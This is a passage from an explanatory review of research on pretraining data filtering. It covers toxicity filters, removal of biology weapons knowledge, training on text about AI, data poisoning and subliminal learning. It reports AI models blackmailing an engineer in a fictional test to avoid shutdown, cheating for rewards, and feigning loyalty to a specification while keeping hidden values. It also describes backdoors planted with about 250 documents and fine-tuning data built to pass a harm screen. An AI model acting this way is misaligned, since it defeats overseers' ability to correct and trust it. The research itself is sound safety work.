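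The team suggests that question-answering scores may have fallen because the models had less text to train on. This cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the team's quality filters removed 27 per cent of C4 and raised the average score by 1.2.

Quality filters increased toxic output in these experiments. Well-written text can still be offensive. Books scored high for quality but contained more profanity and sexual content than any other part of the Pile. Removing them from the training data cut toxic output by about 6 per cent, while removing Wikipedia raised it by about 4 per cent.

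### Harmless text that toxicity filters remove

The original developers of C4 used a cruder method, deleting every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. The list was first used to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into groups by vocabulary. Only 31 per cent of the pages were in largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, law and politics. In a small manual check, 36 per cent of the deleted pages that mentioned "gay" and 22 per cent of those that mentioned "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual.

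The list removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. These figures are uncertain because the software that identified the dialects was trained on tweets and may have mislabelled web pages.

The word list was also inefficient. In tests by Longpre and colleagues, it removed 21 per cent of C4 and cut toxic output by 26 per cent. Filtering with Perspective cut toxic output by nearly as much, 24 per cent, while removing 14 per cent of the text.

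*What Are They Filtering Out?* compares how five harm filters affect sentences that name people. One filter, a word list, removed 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of mentions of Western men. The other four removed less than 1 per cent of mentions of any group, but the most affected group was always women from either Western or post-colonial backgrounds. Pornography accounts for some of the difference, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed. The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. One classifier flagged only 36 per cent of the sentences that another flagged.

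These audits count missing text but do not show how its absence affects a model. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) provide indirect evidence in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 after pretraining. One method multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

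The researchers trace this to the comments the methods were trained on. Annotators who do not know African American English often label it toxic, and many abusive comments are about minorities, so a classifier learns to treat words like "gay" and "Muslim" as signs of toxicity. A pretraining filter trained on the same labels would probably have the same bias.

### Whether a model needs to see toxic text

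In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that including some toxic text in pretraining makes a model's toxicity easier to remove later. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on C4 and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the 4chan share from 0 to 25 per cent. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. The table gives average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

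| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example responses | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse responses | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Adding 4chan text to the pretraining data made the untreated model more toxic, which agrees with the *Guide*, but every treatment for toxicity then worked better. The benefit was small for training on example responses, one of the most common kinds of post-training. Steering pushes the model's internal activity away from the direction associated with toxicity as the model writes. With steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10 per cent of the data was 4chan text, and it rose again with larger shares.

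Li and colleagues explain this by the way a model represents concepts. It has more concepts than dimensions in which to keep them apart, so their directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its greatest overlap with any other concept j:

entanglement = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are vectors of length 1 that give the concepts' directions. The value is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy model, a rare feature became less entangled as the team added more examples of it. If toxicity behaves the same way, suppressing it in a model that has seen little toxic text will disturb other concepts too.

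The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Strong steering harmed general prediction more in the 4chan model, raising its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 in the clean model. But with medium steering, the 4chan model had about the same loss as the strongly steered clean model and less than half the toxicity.

The result suggests that removing nearly all toxic text from pretraining data can make post-training harder. It does not mean that developers should add 4chan to their data, because C4 had already lost most of its toxic text, whereas an unfiltered crawl contains some.

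In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found something similar for harmful requests. They scored web text for safety and trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of it. They then trained each model to refuse harmful requests, and at first every model refused nearly all of them. Further training on school mathematics problems weakened the refusals, more in some models than in others.

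| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| All of the text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With mildly unsafe text rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| With refusals based on the most harmful text as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest text made the model less safe, perhaps because it had never learned what harmful requests look like. The difference is only 5 points and could be partly due to chance. Rewriting the unsafe text worked better than deleting it. Marking harmful passages with a tag, and avoiding that tag when the model wrote its answers, reduced the figure further, to about 8 per cent.

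In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on a larger scale, with 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens. A classifier identified 5.5 per cent of the tokens as harmful. One model trained on all the text, and another was not trained to predict the harmful documents. For other models, they kept the harmful documents and used a language model to add short comments, in the voice of an assistant with good values, to those documents and to an equal amount of harmless text. After identical post-training, the models trained with the comments were better at refusing harmful requests than the other two. The benefit shrank when the post-training examples did not match the voice of the comments.

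Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from measuring behaviour at different stages of training. Filtering makes the base model less toxic, but exposure to bad examples may help once post-training begins. To test this directly, researchers could train otherwise identical models on different amounts of naturally occurring harmful text, then give them all the same post-training. Before and after post-training, they would measure how often the models produce toxic text and how often they help with harmful requests. They should also repeat the comparison with other post-training methods, since the benefit that Li and colleagues found depended heavily on the method.

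### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering could keep a model from learning biology relevant to weapons. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models because anyone can download the parameters and train them further, which may undo refusals learned in post-training. They used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on neighbouring topics, as a safer stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

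Their filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for technical terms, which a language model had drawn from about 24,000 documents on these topics. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the training data without further checks. A classifier then processes the remaining documents and discards those it labels as relevant to these topics. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training, because the classifier processed only a small part of the data.

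To be cautious, the team removed every pretraining document that the keyword search flagged, 8.42 per cent of the total. In midtraining, the "strong" filter also removed every flagged document, 9.36 per cent of the total. The "weak" filter removed only the flagged documents that the classifier also labelled harmful, 4.96 per cent of the total, so nearly half of the flagged midtraining documents were classified as harmless.

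The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. For the filtered models, the team repeated a little of the data so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing would score 25, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of a topic.

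The filtered models showed no loss of ability on tests of common sense, reading and 53 academic subjects outside biology. The team also tested school and college biology, but left out virology and medical genetics because those questions overlap with WMDP-Bio. A medical student would be most likely to notice a loss in those two subjects.

Filtering's advantage was clearest when the team trained the finished models on text about the unwanted topic. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected only in post-training. Training on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

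This protection has limits. The 300 million tokens are only about 0.05 per cent of the text the model originally trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that training for longer would cost little. They think it would be harder to obtain good text on a truly dangerous subject.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When a question came with a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, so the two methods work best together, though no combination withstood every test.

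The team tried adding false information about the topic to the midtraining data, hoping to confuse the filtered models further. This had no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores. The models may have learned enough about the subject to guess better.

### Why knowledge may be easier to remove

O'Brien and colleagues suggest why their results differ from those for toxicity. A model does not need precise information to be rude or to go along with a harmful request, and it may need bad examples to learn what to avoid. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes filtering as apparently more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

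Rathi and Radford (2026) provide some support for this explanation in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medical text, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared deleting whole documents with hiding individual tokens. If a travel article has one paragraph about treating malaria, the token filter hides that paragraph and keeps the rest.

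Filtering was more effective for larger models. With document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. With token filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. The token-filtered model also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one, so it could recognise which questions to refuse despite knowing less about medicine.

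*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that models need to train on hazardous text, because dangerous and harmless questions in a field often use the same vocabulary. The method puts a marker before hazardous sentences during further pretraining and trains the model on refusals. Models kept 93 per cent of their original score on the academic test MMLU while doing poorly on the hazardous questions. Because the model still trains on the hazardous text, the method is probably better suited to developers that keep control of their models than to those that publish the parameters.

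*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out that any filter with labelling errors must either miss dangerous text or discard useful text. It proposes instead to direct knowledge of a topic into a fixed set of parameters during training, which the developer can later erase. In a model trained on Wikipedia, removing biology this way preserved more general knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of biology knowledge.

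*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also used medicine as the test subject. It combined filtering with active suppression, which repeatedly adjusts the model during pretraining to make it worse at predicting the unwanted text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

All of these models are small. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from related science, or find them with a search tool. None of these experiments tests whether a model at the scale of the leading systems could work them out.

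### What developers say about their own filters

Leading developers filter their pretraining data for safety, according to Rathi and Radford, who cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. O'Brien and colleagues list 2025 statements about filtering from the same three companies and Anthropic. They note that in these statements no developer explains precisely what it removed, how much, by what method or how it checked the result. A developer could truthfully say that it filtered harmful content whether it removed only pornography or removed a twelfth of its documents to limit the model's knowledge of biology.

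The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is a little more specific. Its section on safety filtering names sexual content and personal data, and says detection tailored to individual harms will come later. It gives no figures for how much text the filters removed.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* surveys 55 technical reports and describes how their accounts of filtering have become less detailed. The developers of C4 released versions with and without the word-list filter, so Dodge and colleagues could examine the deleted pages. By contrast, Google says only that it used rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content from Gemma's training data. The reports for ten of the surveyed models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, do not mention any such filter.

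Vague statements about filtering also make it hard to tell safety filtering from censorship. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments and companies could misuse alignment methods, warns that filters can remove viewpoints as well as dangerous content, including from public datasets that other developers reuse.

A developer can describe a filter for dangerous text without publishing the text. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models and reported what share of documents they removed at each stage, but kept the removed documents private.

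## Does text about AI change how a model behaves?

Developers who filter out toxic or dangerous text usually leave in a great deal of text about AI, including novels about murderous computers, news reports about chatbots and research papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. Some researchers worry that a model trained on this text will act like the AIs described there once post-training turns it into an assistant.

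Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who writes as TurnTrout, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that a powerful model trained to predict a blog post about powerful models having bad goals is more likely to adopt bad goals. He calls this self-fulfilling misalignment. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users do not want. Turner has also called the problem "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

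The hypothesis relies on two ideas about how models learn. The first is that a model can act on a statement that appears only in its training documents. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an experiment in which training a model on documents stating that language models often cheat to earn rewards made it cheat more. The second, which Minder and colleagues also build on, is that a base model learns to imitate many characters, and post-training selects and combines some of them to make the assistant. If most of the AI characters in the data behave badly, the assistant might inherit some of that behaviour.

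*Alignment Pretraining* uses the term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model shows when asked to act as a particular character, such as an AI assistant. This prior is the starting point for post-training. Suppose a prompt tells a base model that it is an AI assistant and that its owner is about to switch it off. If the assistant resists in 30 of 100 continuations, the prior in that situation is 30 per cent misaligned.

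### Training models on different accounts of AI

*Alignment Pretraining* tested the hypothesis with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model trained on ordinary data, and another on data from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. The other two trained on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents about AIs behaving either badly or well, which made up about 1 per cent of the tokens.

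The blocklist flagged 9.30 per cent of the pretraining data. It caught any document that contained a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "RLHF", and any that mentioned an intelligent machine and contained a negative word such as "kills" or "dangerous". The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so the filter also removed a news report about a public meeting on military ethics. The team replaced the removed text with repeats of other documents.

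To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios with two choices each, based on writing about AI safety. In one, an AI has to design its own successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, even if its own preferences are lost. Or it can make the successor loyal to the AI's own values while convincing evaluators that it follows the specification.

The main set has 2,671 questions, and for each one the team generated about 2,800 documents of each kind. The documents were research papers, news articles, stories and other texts in which an AI faces a similar situation, makes the aligned or misaligned choice and explains why it rejected the alternative. The team generated no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook. The table shows how often the base models made the misaligned choice.

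| Text about AI in the training data | Main questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The team asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model with no preference would score 50 per cent. The ordinary model did only slightly better than chance, and the model trained on extra misaligned documents did not differ from chance. Neither had clearly learned to prefer bad behaviour. Only the aligned documents had a large effect, giving the model trained on them a strong preference for the good option.

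The filtered model's lower score shows that text about AI affects behaviour, but not that negative portrayals of AI are the cause, because the blocklist also removed neutral and favourable ones. Filtering added little once the training data included the aligned documents, reducing the rate of misaligned choices from 9 per cent to 4 per cent.

### What remains after post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training on about 2 million example conversations and over 250,000 pairs of better and worse responses. The team retested them, instructing them to be helpful, honest and harmless. On the main questions, the ordinary model now made the misaligned choice 34 per cent of the time and the filtered model 28 per cent. The model trained on aligned documents stayed at 9 per cent, so its advantage was smaller than before post-training but still large.

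The model trained on misaligned documents scored 21 per cent, better than the ordinary model. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to suppress in post-training, as Li and colleagues found with text from 4chan. But results from adding the documents later fit this explanation less well. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the main questions, with the same instruction after post-training.

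| When the team added the documents | Aligned: base model | Aligned: after post-training | Misaligned: base model | Misaligned: after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 9% | 9% | 51% | 21% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 14% | 67% | 42% |
| A short extra stage after midtraining | 1% | 9% | 74% | 43% |

Misaligned documents added late in training had the effect Turner's hypothesis predicts. They pushed the base model well past 50 per cent and left the finished model worse than the ordinary one. It is unclear why a larger number, spread over all of training, had the opposite effect. The team trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000, so chance could account for some of the difference.

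About 500 million tokens of aligned documents added in the late extra stage worked as well, measured after post-training, as 5.5 billion spread throughout training, so a developer could improve an existing base model without starting over. The aligned documents lowered the average score on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 points. When the team added them throughout training, scores fell by 11 points each on school science and everyday physical reasoning and by 5 on mathematics, while the other four changed by 2 points or less.

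The improvement also persisted after further training on multiple-choice questions and computer code. It gave no protection against emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. All four models became broadly misaligned when the team fine-tuned them on dangerous medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports.

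### What two-choice questions can show

The good answer to each of these questions is obvious. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1 per cent of the time when asked to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 per cent of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. A small model could therefore do well by learning to recognise the answer that sounds responsible, which is easier than behaving responsibly over a long task.

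The held-out questions have no matching documents, but they are a limited check because the same model wrote them in the same format about many of the same subjects, such as deception and seeking power. The test still measures something beyond the wording of the documents, because the models fine-tuned on harmful advice also did much worse on it.

The ordinary model was also easy to improve on. Given the same instruction, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models of similar size made the misaligned choice on 8 and 13 per cent of the main questions, without training on these documents. Both are more capable and had fuller post-training. Adding aligned documents to their data might have helped much less.

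In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a stronger model, about the size of the company's reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of aligned documents, another on the same amount of misaligned documents and a third on neither. They then used reinforcement learning to train all three to reason through mathematics and coding problems. They left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents.

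On the two-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller and all three scored well. The differences mostly disappeared on tests that were less like the documents. In ordinary conversation, the models trained on either kind of document tended to behave slightly better than the copy trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, for example on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

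OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make the idea of misbehaviour more prominent in the model, which then learns good behaviour faster in later training. That would also help explain why early misaligned documents did no lasting harm in the smaller models. If this explanation is right, how much a model reads about AI misbehaviour may matter more than whether the AI in the story resists temptation. The researchers tried one kind of document and added it only in midtraining, so other documents could still work.

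### Documents about the character a developer wants

Anthropic trains its models on a different kind of document that draws on Claude's constitution. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) describe the constitution in *Scaling Laws* as a 20,000-word account of the model's values, character and ethical framework. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* that the company turned to such documents after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down.

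The researchers concluded that the models' safety training had covered conversations but not work with tools, so in an unfamiliar situation the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AIs. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had improved the character called Claude more than the model's general idea of an AI. The researchers think that idea probably came from science fiction, but they did not train a model without science fiction to check.

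Instead, they trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations, with narration explaining the AI's reasons and state of mind. Models that recalled more facts from the constitution also tended to blackmail less, so the training affected their behaviour as well as their recall.

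*Alignment Pretraining* had found little benefit from training on public-domain stories rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The researchers suspect that most of the text was plot and scenery, and that a small model could not apply lessons from low-stakes stories to high-stakes choices. Anthropic, by contrast, used far more capable models and stories that spelled out the reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues are not sure which features of the stories matter.

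The effect of Anthropic's documents lasted through reinforcement learning, whereas the effect of OpenAI's faded. The two experiments differed in several ways. Anthropic's documents explained a set of values, while OpenAI's showed AIs making particular choices. The reinforcement learning also differed, with Anthropic rewarding harmless behaviour and OpenAI rewarding correct answers in mathematics and code. Either difference could be responsible, because nobody has yet swapped the documents while keeping the later training the same.

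Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the blackmail tests. The company also improved its post-training, so the documents alone do not explain that score. In one experiment, training on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma cut bad behaviour on several such tests to almost nothing. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents, conversations and more varied reinforcement learning each added to the effect of the others.

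Minder and colleagues tested whether it is better to introduce a character early in training, using comments written in the voice of a well-meaning assistant. One model trained on these comments throughout pretraining, and another trained on the same comments only in midtraining. After the same post-training, the model that had the comments throughout pretraining chose the safer option more often in two-choice dilemmas that neither had trained on. The gap was about 4 percentage points for models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points for models with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens.

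Midtraining was enough to make the model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers. The team also removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of its constitution. The model trained on the comments throughout pretraining still cited that article about a fifth as often as it did after the full post-training, while a model trained without the comments never cited it. Pretraining can therefore affect what an assistant says about its values in cases that post-training leaves out. However, these models are small, and none went through reinforcement learning.

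### When later training points the other way

Developers hope that such documents will guide a model in situations that post-training doesn't cover or leaves ambiguous. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a fictional world where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model can either follow a charter that shares the work fairly or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice.

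When following the charter later conflicted with saving money, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. A second version, trained on documents about maximising profit, chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time after training on the same examples. The examples fitted both motives, and the documents determined which one each model learned from them. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with examples of breaking the charter to save money, the first model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time.

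An evaluator who only asked that model about its values would have missed the change, because in conversation it still recited the charter and expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit.

The researchers also checked whether the documents could teach rules that the fine-tuning examples never showed. The charter had seven clauses, two of which never affected the right answer in the examples. Training on documents about the charter raised compliance with those two from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model, and from 26 to 37 per cent in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing an AI applying them. This is a problem for the method's most ambitious use, preparing a model for situations that nobody can demonstrate in advance.

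Baines and colleagues ran most of these experiments only once, in an invented setting. Real post-training is much larger and more varied, and it is more likely to contain accidental conflicts. For example, a developer might train a model on documents about honesty and then, through a badly designed reward, teach it to hide failed tests in its code. On this evidence, the reward would probably have a stronger effect than the documents. *Teaching Claude Why* similarly warns that its methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in training that encourages cheating.

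In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to contain this kind of damage by first training models on documents saying that AIs misbehave only in a special research mode, marked by an invented token. They then fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on risky advice, with the token in its instructions. Without the token, the model gave risky advice in 21 per cent of its answers, compared with 49 per cent for a model fine-tuned the same way but not trained on the documents. The method did not work reliably on models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. It was also no better than the simpler method of explicitly telling the model to give harmful advice during fine-tuning, so that it does not learn to do so by default.

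### Whether people should write less about dangerous AI

The hypothesis is awkward for people who write about AI risk, since their warnings become training data. The scenario about designing a successor was inspired by a passage in *AI 2027*, a forecast in which an AI faces that choice. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast, responds to the concern in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. The group argues that one more story has almost no effect given how much text a model is trained on, and that if such text is harmful, developers should clean their data instead of asking everyone to stop writing it. It also thinks that pretraining influences alignment less than post-training does.

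The experiments support the first argument. Billions of tokens of stories about misaligned AIs, spread through pretraining, moved the base model's score by only 6 points and did not make the finished assistant worse. One more novel or blog post would make no measurable difference. The results from OpenAI and from Baines and colleagues also support the view that post-training has more influence than pretraining when they conflict. The blackmail case suggests that pretraining matters more in situations that post-training did not cover, which may be the ones developers have not thought to test.

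Adding good examples worked better than filtering in the one study that compared them, so developers have easier options than removing all discussion of AI. They can also add text that favours disputed values, and outsiders could plant such text without the developers' knowledge. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that documents describing AI users, rather than AI systems, also change how much models trust and cooperate.

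Text about AI added to training data would be hard to spot in most published accounts of that data. The 500 million tokens that cut a base model's misaligned choices from 45 to 1 per cent made up less than 0.1 per cent of its training data. A breakdown by type of text would count them as "synthetic data", along with rewritten mathematics pages. Anthropic has published its constitution and an account of how it trains models on documents about that constitution, which gives outsiders much more information. Even so, Baines and colleagues had to build their tests from public descriptions of the method, and they expect that leading developers have more effective versions that the researchers do not know about.

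## Can a small or model-written part of the data change behaviour unnoticed?

Developers added the documents about well-behaved AIs on purpose and in large quantities. Outsiders can change narrower behaviours with far less text, without the developer knowing. Developers may also overlook the effects of text that looks harmless or that another model wrote.

### A few hundred planted documents

Data poisoning means planting text in training data to change how a model behaves. Anyone can publish a web page that may end up in Common Crawl. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model.

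Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents scattered at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. With three seeds for each combination, they trained 72 models in total. The planted documents taught one narrow behaviour, writing gibberish after a particular phrase.

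A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent (about one token in 620,000) for the largest.

The result seems to conflict with *Hubble*, in which models memorised a passage less well when the researchers spread the same number of copies through more text. One possible reason is that reciting a passage takes dozens of exact predictions, while this behaviour is one crude response to one phrase. The phrase also appears nowhere else in the data, so no other text teaches the model to respond differently. Much more of the data shapes a model's general attitudes, which may be why even billions of tokens about misbehaving AIs had little effect in *Alignment Pretraining*. The result therefore doesn't show that 250 documents could change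 a model's politics or honesty.

Souly and colleagues also resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model from a checkpoint and taught it to switch from English to German after a particular phrase. The number of planted documents again mattered more than their percentage. Further training on ordinary text gradually weakened the behaviour, and they did not test whether it survived post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that planted behaviour can survive ordinary post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, though it was much weaker in a single run with only 2,500 planted documents.

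Ordinary tests would miss such behaviour because it appears only after the trigger phrase. A list of sources would not reveal the planted pages, since they would be among the billions from Common Crawl. Someone with a searchable copy of the data could find them, but only if they knew what to look for.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A developer who reads all the training text may still miss something that changes the model's behaviour. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a "teacher" model, told that it loves owls, continued lists of numbers. The researchers discarded every output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" on the rest. The student started from the same base model as the teacher and was never given the instruction about owls, but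 it often named the owl as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning.

The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn to match how often it used each number. These lists still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the preference in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. According to Cloud and colleagues' theory, when two models start from the same parameters, training one to imitate the other's numbers also moves it towards the other's preferences.

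Cloud and colleagues concluded that the teacher and student must share a base model. Tang and colleagues found that sharing one makes a large difference but is not strictly necessary. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table includes only students that were more likely to name the animal than every control was, and gives the median increase in that probability.

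| What the teacher and student share | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 35.3 points | 9.6 points |
| Starting parameters only | 6.0 points | 2.1 points |
| Pretraining data (for Pythia, its order) only | 1.9 points | 3.4 points |
| Neither | 0.8 points | 2.5 points |

The table overstates the typical effect between different models because it leaves out the students that did not beat every control. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between a Qwen model and an OLMo model for preferences about cats, dogs and tigers. This is mildly reassuring about Olmo 3, whose developers used Qwen3 to rewrite mathematics pages. But ordinary prose can carry more than lists of numbers can. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a preference passed between different models through answers to everyday instructions,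 even after filters had removed every mention of its subject. Later readers could often find subtle traces of the preference in those answers.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and usually disappeared when they tested the student with different background instructions from those used in training.

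Feng and colleagues also found a large gap between students trained on 25,800 number lists. The student with the smallest set of added parameters named the cat 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student whose parameters were all trainable. With far more data, however, fully trainable students acquired the preference too. Tang and colleagues also produced the effect while training all the parameters of a small model. Calling the effect an "artifact" therefore seems too strong, although it is clearly sensitive to the training set-up.

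All of these experiments concern training after pretraining. The effect should be weak in pretraining itself, because a model trained from scratch starts from random parameters that it would not normally share with the model that wrote its data. Shared starting parameters are much easier to get in post-training, where a company might use its current assistant to write examples for a new version built on the same base model.

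### Data that passes a screen on its own

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Claude to write fine-tuning data that would pass a screen for harmful content but still make a small research model misaligned. Claude succeeded after enough attempts.

Screening can also fail because the effect of one dataset depends on the others. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. When they fine-tuned the original model on those lists alone, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on both sets, the model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

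In the first set, Michael's name and the task of listing numbers always occur together. Training tends to link German to the task, so it has no effect on ordinary questions. The second set contains the same task without any link to German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model. When the two sets contain the same kind of task, the share of the trait that a student should show after seeing the name is:

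share = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + n))

Here p is the number of lists written for Michael and n the number written for others. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With the team's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3 per cent for 5,000 of Michael's lists alone and 76 per cent after adding the 100,000 written for others.

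The effect was smaller for a harmful trait. The team fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating to pass a test, each with an instruction that invited it. Adding ordinary answers raised the rate of misaligned responses from 7 to 16 per cent when that instruction was present, and made little difference when it was not. Unrelated text had less effect than similar text, and none in the German experiment.

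Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned only two small language models and did not test pretraining. If something similar happens in pretraining, checking each dataset separately would predict the result poorly, because pretraining mixes every document with much similar text. Developers who reuse one another's datasets could then each publish an accurate description of a harmless collection without anyone having examined the combination.

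### Pages that developers rewrite on purpose

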